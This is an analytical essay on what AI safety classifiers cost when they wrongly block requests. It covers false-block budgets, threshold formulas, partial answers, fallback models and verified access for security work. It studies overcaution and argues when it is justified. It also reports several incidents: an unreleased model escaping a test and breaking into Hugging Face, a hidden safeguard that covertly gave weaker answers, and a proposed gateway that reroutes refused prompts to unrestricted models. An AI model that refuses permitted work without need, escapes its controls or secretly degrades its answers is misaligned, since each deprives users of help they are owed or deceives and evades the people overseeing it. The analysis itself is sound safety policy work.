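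How scarce a capability is depends on the task and changes over time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that Fable 5 without safeguards can hack as well as Mythos, so an attacker who switched to another model at launch would have had to settle for a much less capable one. But weaker models could already find flaws like those in Amazon's report, and by September an open-weight model could also build complete exploits.

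### Lost monitoring

Developers can learn from harmful attempts even when the safeguard fails. Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of misuse and has promised to notify the US government of significant ones. Developers can do none of this once a person runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

*The safety penalty*, an opinion piece from Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports that state-sponsored hackers moved their research to self-hosted models after AI companies banned them. Unlike false blocks, these bans were presumably justified, but the example still shows what a developer loses when a dangerous user leaves for any reason.

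Driving people away from a product is worse for safety when the product is monitored. Suppose, in the invented example, that monitoring prevents half of the harm that gets past either safeguard and nobody monitors the alternative. Safeguard A would then be better only if the alternative could do less than about 17% as much harm as the original product, rather than 34%, as before.

The developer also loses some information when harmless users leave. If security engineers take their blocked work elsewhere, the developer will have fewer real examples of requests it should allow.

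### Defenders who can't use the best tools

A false block can also reduce safety by interrupting people who protect others. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an AI agent that had taken tens of thousands of actions. Its security team first tried a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked the work, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Cisco Talos identifies the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had removed its safeguards.

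The block did not stop the investigation, and GLM 5.2 was reportedly about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the loss was mostly time. Cisco Talos believes the switch delayed the response but doesn't estimate by how much. Hugging Face had other reasons to use its own computers. The Israeli news site CTech notes that doing so kept stolen credentials and evidence inside the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also has a business interest in open models, which he praised after the incident.

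Other organisations might have lost more. Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day and could set one up during an attack, but a hospital or a small manufacturer might have had to read the logs by hand. Routine defence suffers too. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that switched to open-weight models because both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol balked at a security review of the team's own project.

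Cisco Talos argues that such blocks favour attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is only partly true, because attackers who have to use an open-weight model lose access to the strongest models. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes this as a dilemma because the same tools help both attackers and defenders. Blocking both sides equally is still worthwhile if attackers would have gained more from the better model than defenders would, but not if attackers already have something nearly as good, because then only the defenders lose much.

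Defenders raised the same objection when the government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June. Within three days, roughly 100 security professionals had signed an open letter saying that the decision took the best models away from defenders without a risk that justified it (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. A suspension harms defenders far more than a classifier that blocks some of their requests, so the letter is weak evidence of where a classifier's threshold should be.

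### Distrust and political pressure

False alarms can weaken a warning even for people who never turn it off. Cox and colleagues describe a theory of driver behaviour in which each experience with a feature affects how much the driver trusts it, and so how likely the driver is to accept it next time. A warning's protection therefore also depends on how often people heed it. If 80% of drivers leave a warning on but heed only half of its alerts, it gives the same benefit as one that 40% leave on and always heed.

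The same reasoning applies to approval prompts in coding agents, which protect nobody if the user clicks through them. It applies much less to a classifier that blocks a request outright, because the block works even if the user thinks it was wrong. Distrust could still do harm if people who have met many pointless refusals start ignoring a model's warnings about, say, a dangerous combination of medicines. That is plausible, but it would take an experiment to show that it happens.

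False blocks can also give people a reason to oppose safeguards in general. Forlini reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, used the Hugging Face case to argue that American models should not be limited on tasks that Chinese models perform. Nothing suggests that his remark changed any rule, but there is a precedent. When Congress ended the seat-belt interlock requirement, it also restricted even reminder chimes.

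Companies can remove safeguards without waiting for a change of policy. Cisco Talos suggests, among other measures, a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends each refused prompt to an unrestricted model the organisation controls. This would save analysts time when a prompt is wrongly blocked, but it would also reroute prompts that were correctly blocked, including those from a rogue employee or an intruder with a stolen password. Cisco Talos also wants organisations to set their own safeguards, but an organisation that builds the gateway and postpones the safeguards will have made an occasional workaround permanent.

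### How far the comparison with drivers holds

The comparison with cars works best when an AI safeguard protects the user, as approval prompts and safeguards for people in distress mostly do. If a suicidal person leaves ChatGPT because of its safety routing and confides in a model with no such protection, they are less safe.

Safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons protect other people from the user. A novelist who cancels a subscription over a false block was never going to build a weapon, so the cancellation has almost no direct effect on safety, although the developer loses revenue and the novelist loses a useful tool. By contrast, every driver who switches off lane warnings loses some protection, because anyone can drift out of a lane.

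The use rate that matters for these safeguards is therefore the rate among people who would do harm, which is much harder to measure. Drivers who turn off the lane warning aren't planning to drift off the road, but attackers have a strong reason to look for the product with the weakest safeguards. Even if 87% of AI users have a strict product, the share of attackers who use one may be far lower. Cancellation figures for all users would be of almost no help in estimating that share.

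Drivers also have an off switch, which returns the car to how it would be without the feature. Most users of AI models have to get around a classifier or stop using the model, which takes more effort. A high use rate is therefore only weak evidence that users accept the safeguard, as it is for car features whose off switches are buried in menus.

A published jailbreak or altered open-weight model can also reach thousands of people, including attackers, whereas a driver who disables a lane warning changes only one car.

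The lesson from cars applies less strongly to the most dangerous capabilities. Annoying safeguards drive away users there too, but most of those users were harmless. The exceptions are defenders, whose work protects others, and people who might do harm if it were easy but would not look for another model.

### The case for deliberate overcaution

Overcaution is easiest to defend when a model is new and can do something dangerous that no other available model can. People who leave then can't do comparable harm with another model. In the invented example, the strict safeguard is the better choice in this situation, even though three times as many people leave.

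At launch, a developer knows least about how its safeguards will fail, because tests before release can't include every trick that millions of users will try. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it uses its safety margin partly to guard against those it has not found. A strict safeguard also forces attackers to make more attempts, and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice them.

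The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a developer can correct them. If a classifier is too strict, the developer can relax it a few weeks later, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards in August. Some users will have lost time and a few will not come back. If the classifier is too loose and someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon, no update can undo the harm. When a developer doesn't know which mistake it is making, it is reasonable to start with stricter safeguards and relax them later.

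Critics can accept all of this and still object to how long overcaution lasts. A missed harm could make headlines, whereas false blocks take a few minutes from each of many people. A developer that expects to be blamed for the first but not the second will tend to keep a wide margin after the reasons for it have gone. Anthropic's record since the launch is fairly reassuring. The company describes the margin as adjustable, and reported blocks fell with each revision from August to November. But Anthropic had impatient customers and strong competitors, and a developer without them might have moved more slowly.

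A wide safety margin also doesn't reliably protect a company from political trouble. In June, the government restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that, according to Anthropic, had only reached the margin.

The case for overcaution is therefore much stronger for some tasks than for others. It was weak for searching source code for ordinary flaws, which Anthropic has since allowed. It remains strong for biological weapons if Anthropic is right that its model can give help unavailable elsewhere. A few rival models will answer even plainly dangerous biology questions, but their answers may not be good enough to help much. To judge whether a strict biology safeguard still prevents harm, a developer would have to test how good those answers are.

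## Setting a budget for false blocks

A developer that decides some overcaution is worthwhile must still decide how many false blocks to allow and who will face them. Research on office security suggests that people tolerate only so much interruption, so a developer can treat that tolerance as a budget. It can then use a simple formula to calculate how likely harm must be to justify a block.

### The compliance budget

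Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the burden a rule put on them against its benefit to them, and also considered how they thought it affected the company. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a point, then comply less. They called this limited willingness the compliance budget, and argued that a company should manage it like a financial budget and use it where compliance matters most.

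If the paper is right, people may ignore an easy and useful rule because earlier rules have used up their patience. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a talk that draws on the paper, adds that the burden accumulates over tasks and that perceived burden matters more than measurable burden. An approval prompt that takes two seconds to answer may therefore burden a programmer much more than those two seconds suggest if it breaks their concentration.

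Seventeen interviews can show how people think about security rules, but not how large the budget is or how quickly it recovers. *Comply or die is dead* analysed interviews with 126 employees and again found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work. This strengthens the evidence for the conflict, but it doesn't measure the budget either.

The idea of a budget applies most directly to approval prompts, because each one requires effort from the user. A classifier's false blocks use up the user's willingness to reword, wait or keep using the product, and nobody seems to have tested whether that willingness runs out in the same way.

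### When ignoring security advice is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, the average loss is about one second per user per day. A precaution that everybody takes wastes more time than the attack if it takes each person longer than that.

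Herley applied this to phishing, which victimized about 0.37% of users each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. Advice that prevented every case would save users time only if following it took less than 0.36 seconds a day.

Browser warnings about a site's security certificate did even worse. Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm, and estimated that practically all were false alarms. But Herley also pointed out that phishing sites rarely use certificates because a warning might scare off victims. The warnings may therefore prevent some attacks, and counting the users they save would miss this benefit. AI classifiers could have a similar benefit if some people never send a harmful request because they expect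 a block.

The 10-hour figure is an assumption, and Herley acknowledged that data on how often attacks succeed were scarce. The calculations show that ignoring advice can be reasonable, but they don't establish that people ignore it because they have weighed the effort involved.

Herley's argument is about what is good for users, who in these examples would suffer at least some of the harm themselves. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked gets almost no benefit from the classifier, because it protects other people, so getting around it may be rational for the biologist even if the classifier is worthwhile for society. A developer therefore has to count the harm to everyone, which for a biological weapon could be enormous.

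### How likely harm must be to justify a block

Let *p* be the chance that answering a request leads to harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of a false block. Answering has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a harm is 20 times as bad as a false block, the system should block requests that have more than about a 4.8% chance of causing it. If the harm is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, so the system should block a type of request even when nearly 10,000 are harmless for every harmful one.

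The formula assumes that a block prevents the harm and that blocking a harmful request has no downside. If the person could do half as much harm with another model, *H* should include only the half that the block prevents.

The earlier example of a detector that screens a million requests, 100 of them harmful, shows how much the answer depends on *H*. The table adds up the losses from missed harms and false blocks, counting each false block as 1.

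| Setting | Harms missed | False blocks | Total cost if *H* is 20 | Total cost if *H* is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Best threshold for *H* = 20 | 34 | about 190 | about 870 | about 337,000 |
| Original threshold | 5 | 9,999 | about 10,100 | about 60,000 |
| Best threshold for *H* = 10,000 | 2.4 | about 23,500 | about 23,600 | about 47,000 |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 49,995 | about 50,000 | about 60,000 |

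For the lesser harm, the original threshold is five times as bad as having no safeguard. For the greater harm, the original threshold is slightly too lenient and the lower one is too strict. A developer that used one threshold for both harms would make a large mistake about at least one of them.

*p* is hard to estimate when it is this small. If one borderline request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of them to find three. People also disagree about *H*, especially for disasters that have never happened. The formula is therefore more useful for checking whether a threshold is roughly sensible than for setting an exact one.

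### Adding the cost of people who leave

So far, *C* has covered only the interruption. But a false block may also make someone switch the safeguard off or leave for a less safe product. If *c* is the cost of the interruption, *q* the chance that the user leaves because of it, and *L* the safety lost when that user leaves, then

*C* = *c* + *qL*.

These examples use invented numbers, with *c* set to 1.

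| Who gets the false block | *H* | *q* | *L* | *C* | Block when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer who never turns prompts off | 20 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Programmer who may turn prompts off | 20 | 1% | 100 | 2 | 9.1% |
| Novelist blocked by a weapons classifier | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Security engineer blocked by the same classifier | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 6 | 0.06% |

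A 1% chance that a programmer turns approval prompts off nearly doubles the threshold, because the programmer then loses the protection of every later prompt. Losing the novelist doesn't change the threshold. A small chance of losing the security engineer raises it sixfold, but it stays far below 1% because the possible harm is so large.

*L* excludes lost revenue, though the developer will care about it. Not all departures reduce safety, since some people move to a product that is just as safe. Of the three quantities, a developer could best measure *q*, by giving similar users slightly different thresholds within the safety margin and comparing how many stop using the product.

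### Why the unit matters

How often a user sees a false block depends on the number of requests as well as the false-block rate. At a rate of 0.1% per request, and if blocks occur independently, a session of 50 requests has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ chance of at least one, or about 4.9%. Someone who sends 20 requests a week will see about one false block a year on average, while an agent whose classifier checks 1,000 actions a day will see about one a day.

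Averages over sessions, such as the figure of under 5% that Anthropic gave for Fable 5 at launch, can mislead too. An average of 5% could mean that each user is blocked in one session out of 20, or that one user in 25 is blocked in every session and the rest in about 1% of theirs. In the second case, the product would satisfy most customers but be almost useless to the others.

If users' patience works like a budget, the most relevant measure is how many false blocks each person runs into in a week or month. Developers should look at the most affected users as well as the average, because those users are the most likely to look for a workaround.

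### Budgets that developers have used

Developers can avoid assigning a value to *H* by setting a limit on false blocks and catching as many attacks as possible within it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for chemical weapons. It set limits for WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, the test of harmless requests that look suspicious. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and could wrongly block at most 5% of WildChat's single-message requests.

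Without a limit on false blocks, an earlier Anthropic prototype that prioritized resistance to attack refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The later system still blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it is a net increase of only 19 conversations. The true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase was also more noticeable among chemistry questions. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, about 1.74% of traffic was wrongly blocked. Covering more kinds of harm probably explains part of the difference.

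Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.38% with the 0.05% that their 2026 system flagged, but the units seem to differ. The older figure is a share of conversations, while they define theirs as a share of queries. If a conversation contained seven or eight queries and blocks were independent, blocking 0.05% of queries would affect nearly 0.4% of conversations. Their side-by-side comparison shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073% of queries for the previous generation to 0.050% for the new system.

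The saving in computing was much larger. The new system's classifiers need 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation's. If the older classifiers still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new ones would add less than 1%. The first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which clears roughly 99 of every 100 requests it receives. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses a little extra computing but doesn't interrupt the user.

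The new system probably also resists attacks better. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have expected to find three or four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed small classifiers, called probes, that use a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates rather than setting a limit on false blocks. False blocks of ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false blocks of harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2.

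These weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so one missed attack can count far more than one false block even though the false block rate has ten times the weight. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million requests, one percentage point of false blocks is about 10,000 false blocks, while ten percentage points of missed attacks is ten attacks. The weights treat these as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false blocks. If only one request in a million were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as 100,000 false blocks.

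Kramár and colleagues deliberately gave harmless security questions a low weight, accepting occasional false blocks there. In their tests, the probe they selected blocked 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of short, harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Sending the roughly 8% of requests with uncertain probe results to a larger model reduced the overall error. This work informed the probes Google uses in Gemini, but the test results are not Gemini's false-block rates.

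OpenAI also screens requests in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that checks whether a request concerns a dangerous subject such as biology and, if so, triggers a second check that uses more compute. They don't give a false-block rate or limit for this system.

### Dividing the budget

A developer should set a separate limit on false blocks for each type of harm and each group of users. The threshold formula supports separate limits by harm, and the results from Google and Anthropic show that false blocks affect some subjects more than others. The developer can start by grouping users by the subject of their work, which it can often infer from their requests without checking their identity. Some groups may need special access, through a programme like the one for biology that Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes. Setting each limit takes judgement, because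 it depends on *H* and on how much inconvenience it is fair to impose on one group to protect everyone.

All the safeguards should also share one total budget for false blocks, though its size is again a judgement. If five teams each add a classifier with a false-block rate of 0.1% per request, each team can report that its classifier affects only 4.9% of 50-request sessions. Together, the five classifiers affect about 22% of those sessions if their errors are independent. Research on compliance budgets suggests that users feel the combined burden.

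Suppose a developer allows one false block per 100 sessions for ordinary users. It assigns 0.4 to cybersecurity, 0.3 to biology and chemistry and 0.2 to everything else, and keeps 0.1 for emergencies. If a new jailbreak then requires a classifier that adds 0.3, the emergency reserve covers only 0.1. The team has to loosen another safeguard enough to remove 0.2 or get permission to exceed the total. Without a shared total, the team could add the classifier without doing either.

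The total should include false blocks from safeguards that users can't see. Fable 5 initially had hidden safeguards against using it to develop advanced AI models. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A user who gets a worse answer without knowing why can't report a false block, so the developer has to find these cases itself.

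### Checking whether the budget works

The number of false blocks can fall because blocked users leave, so counting them isn't enough. If 1,000 security engineers each run into five false blocks a week and half of them switch to another product, weekly false blocks drop from 5,000 to 2,500 even though the safeguard hasn't improved.

The developer should therefore record what people do after a block. It can count how many reword the request, turn off approval prompts, try a jailbreak or stop asking about the subject, and compare those numbers with the numbers for similar users who weren't blocked. There is good evidence, from counts of cars at dealerships to chat logs, that people use workarounds. It is reasonable to expect that measuring workarounds would lead developers to set better thresholds, but no study discussed here has tested this.

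Every change also needs a test on both harmful and harmless requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences against jailbreaks on six small open-weight models. The table shows some of the results for a Mistral model.

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary safe requests fully refused | Health exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
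| None | 28% | 2% | 42% |
| Self-Defend, which checks the request before answering | 1% | 68% | 10% |
| PPL, which filters out unusual-looking text | 27.5% | 43% | 42% |
| PriorityGoal, which adds safety instructions | 11% | 0% | 16% |

Self-Defend looks excellent if the developer tests only unsafe requests. PriorityGoal looks excellent on both unsafe and ordinary requests, but with it the model gets most of the health questions wrong. PPL hardly improved safety and refused nearly half of ordinary requests, yet Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a default for general-purpose assistants because it needs little computation and preserves exam results. Their own refusal figures make that recommendation hard to accept. The models tested are much weaker than today's best, so the percentages won't apply to current models, but the results are strong evidence for measuring how often a safeguard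 allows unsafe requests, how often it blocks ordinary ones, and how good the model's answers are.

The tests also have to be large enough to detect a change in the rate of false blocks. If a revision halves that rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 harmless requests would contain about ten false blocks before and five after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200,000 requests, the drop from about 200 to 100 would be clear.

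An emergency margin needs a date for narrowing it. When Anthropic added the July classifier to Fable 5, it promised to reduce the extra false blocks but didn't say when. It has also promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, so it will probably need emergency margins again. Fable 5's wide biology margin lasted 59 days, until Anthropic had a better classifier.

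The case for setting a date on a safety margin rests on judgement and on incentives. Herley observed that whoever withdraws outdated security advice bears the risk and gets no benefit, and the same is true of an employee who narrows a safety margin. If the margin has a date, keeping it also requires a decision that someone has to defend.

The safeguard shouldn't loosen automatically on that date if the danger is a biological weapon and the developer still has no better classifier. The team could extend the margin, but only with new test results showing what it still prevents and how many harmless requests it blocks. The developer can keep the date private so that attackers don't wait for it.

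## Making each false block less costly

Even a well-set budget allows some false blocks, so the burden each one puts on the user also matters. A flat refusal burdens the user most, because they get nothing and have to start again. A developer can instead answer part of the request, pass it to a weaker model, or check who the user is and lift the block. In each case, the developer also has to decide how much to tell the user.

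### Partial answers

People mind a partial answer much less than a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 chatbot replies. Each participant took on assigned motives, some harmless and some malicious, and saw prepared replies to eight questions. Some replies were full answers. Others refused outright, refused with a reason, or declined and offered related information instead. The rest were partial answers, which gave general information but nothing the user could act on.

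Participants rated outright refusals worst. Compared with a full answer, a partial answer lowered ratings on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as an outright refusal did. The assigned motive made almost no difference.

These partial answers were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. Replies that openly declined before offering related information did worse, so some of the advantage may come from people not noticing the omission. Someone with real work to do would probably notice sooner than a participant playing a role, since a chemist who needs a temperature can't use a paragraph about why temperature matters. The experiment did not test partial answers that state what they leave out.

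Models rarely give partial answers to harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that 4% of the replies were partial and 17% complied fully. Most models usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user and is likely to irritate someone whose request was harmless. Training may be one reason partial answers are rare. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal.

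The wording of refusals in the training data can also affect how many harmless requests a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small models on refusals with and without a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that". A Llama model trained on refusals with the stock sentence and an explanation answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 71% when trained on the explanation alone. Removing the stock sentence left its compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on one test but raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

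### Safe completion

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent. That model fully answered a question about setting off a firework charge from a distance when it was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same figures. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when given the engineering version, but it told the user it was doing so, pointed to professional standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

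In training, the reward for each reply is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score counts useful alternatives as well as direct answers. These invented scores show the effect.

| Reply to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
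| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Training a model only to refuse correctly does not favor the third reply over the fourth, but the new reward scores the third highest of all four.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completion was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its remaining mistakes were less serious, and its safe answers were more helpful. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, but those models differ in many other ways.

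OpenAI also loosened its policy, which had forbidden answering most requests for advice on wrongdoing, to allow general overviews, such as common methods of car theft. Some of the gain in helpfulness presumably comes from this change. The finding on safety also depends on OpenAI being right that such overviews are harmless.

Some evidence suggests that general answers to ambiguous requests are often unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each containing a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious request for the same task. When models answered the ambiguous prompts in general terms, another model still judged many of the answers unsafe, because they revealed weak points or explained how something dangerous works. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help were judged unsafe much less often. If a user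 asks how burglars defeat a lock, for example, such an answer could explain how to choose a lock that resists them instead of summarising their methods.

The models were also less consistently safe when asked for explanations than when asked for step-by-step plans. They may have learned to screen for instructions more than for the underlying knowledge.

Partial help can take very different forms. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models refused fewer than half of dual-use biology prompts and partly helped with at least 10% of them. That partial help ranged from related harmless information to a full laboratory protocol with a disclaimer.

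### When a partial answer is the best choice

The threshold formula, with its chance of harm *p*, size of harm *H* and cost of a false block *C*, can include partial answers. Suppose a partial answer gives harmless users a share *u* of the value of a full answer and gives harmful users a share *v* of the help they wanted. The expected costs are then:

- full answer: *pH*
- refusal: (1 − *p*)*C*
- partial answer: (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)*C* + *pvH*

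If a harm is 20 times as bad as a false block, and a partial answer keeps 60% of the value but allows 10% of the harm, the partial answer is the best choice when *p* is between about 2% and 23%. If it allows half of the harm, the range shrinks to about 4% to 6%. A partial answer is never the best choice if the share of the harm it allows is at least as large as the share of the value it keeps.

When a harm is 10,000 times as bad as a false block, refusing is better than even the answer that leaks only 10% once *p* passes about 0.06%. Partial answers therefore suit moderate harms much better than biological weapons, unless the developer can be confident that almost nothing useful leaks.

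### Falling back to a weaker model

A fallback sends a blocked request to a weaker model, so the user can still get a complete answer. This adds very little risk if the weaker model is already public, because anyone could have sent it the same request directly. Anthropic says Fable 5 and 5.1 send blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and blocked cyberattack requests to the older Opus 4.8. Both have their own safeguards, so either can block the request too. Õunapuu complained on ./techtipsy that the older model Claude offered also tried to stop his security work.

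After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If a classifier flags the tenth step of a 40-step programming job and nobody changes the model, Opus, the weaker model, does the last 31 steps. OpenAI's safety routing in ChatGPT, by contrast, applied to one message at a time.

Anthropic has a practical reason for staying on Opus. The flagged request remains in the conversation, so going back to Fable may trigger the same classifier again. Editing the earlier message often helps, but this is harder if the trigger was a file the agent read.

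Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or manually send it to a weaker model. A user watching the screen may prefer the pause, because a quick edit could keep the whole job on the stronger model, but the pause could waste hours when an agent is working overnight.

Software that uses Claude through the API has no automatic fallback unless its developer sets one up. Without one, a blocked request returns a stop reason with the status code that normally means success. A program that checks only the status code could mistake the block for a finished answer.

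The fallback can also cost money. When a biology classifier blocks a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request, and the answer from Opus costs extra. The charge is meant to make it more expensive for attackers to probe the safeguards, but users Anthropic blocks by mistake pay it too. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests it blocks at the same stage.

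Researchers have a further problem when the model switches halfway through an analysis, because the results then come from two models. IntuitionLabs (2026) recommends recording the exact model and every fallback, and repeating any analysis that matters. Researchers can do this only if they can tell that a switch has happened.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

At launch, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that applied to work on building frontier AI models, such as training infrastructure. The model still answered but deliberately gave less effective help. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users could learn from the card that the safeguard existed, but they couldn't tell whether it had weakened a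 particular answer.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could cover a narrower set of requests, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

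An attacker who sees a notice after every block can change a few words, try again and soon learn where the boundary is, so the developer needs a wider safety margin. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be. A well-funded AI company could probably do that by comparing many of Fable's answers with those of other models, so hiding the safeguard would mainly slow down attackers with less time or skill.

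A false block also wastes much more of a user's time when the safeguard is hidden. A visible block may waste a minute, while a programmer who trusts a deliberately weakened answer may spend an hour looking for the fault in their own code. With those figures, a hidden safeguard would waste less of harmless users' time only if it made fewer than a sixtieth as many false blocks as a visible one.

Secretly making some answers worse also harms people whose answers the safeguard leaves alone. If 0.03% of answers are secretly worse, a machine-learning engineer with a disappointing result can't tell whether it is one of them, and so doesn't know whether to correct it or take the question to another model.

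Critics included people who usually support safety measures. According to Goldman, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it appalling to lose access to the best models covertly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

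Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. It has not published rates from before and after, but by September it listed frontier model development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. That suggests the wider margin was needed only temporarily, if at all. Anthropic had also used visible safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start, and it is hard to see why safeguards against helping a competitor train a model should be more secret.

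Partial answers that hide what they leave out have the same fault on a smaller scale. GPT-5's reply to the firework question avoids this fault because the user learns the figures are missing and can look for them in the manufacturer's data. Disclosing the gap may make people like the answer less, but it also makes them less likely to rely on it by mistake.

### Verified access

With verified access, a developer checks a user's identity and purpose and then loosens the safeguards. This lowers *p* in the threshold formula. Suppose 10% of requests to confirm that a software flaw is exploitable come from attackers, and the checks keep out nine in ten attackers but hardly any defenders. Only about 1% of the requests from verified users then come from attackers. If helping an attacker is 20 times as bad as a false block, the developer should block these requests from the public but allow them from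 verified users.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting its emphasis in April from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic offered a single level of access until October and now has three. The table compares the tiers that most security workers would apply for, based on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

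| | Anthropic Defense Access | Anthropic Red Team Access | OpenAI Daybreak Blue | OpenAI Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Organisations | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Advanced authorised testing |
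| Main checks | Photo ID, perhaps a live selfie; registration details for a business | Business checks, proof of security work, staff background checks | For individuals: ID, paid plan, hardware security key | Review of the organisation |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None given | None given |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Approval brings no exemption | Approval brings no exemption |

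Anthropic's third tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target time for finishing the review.

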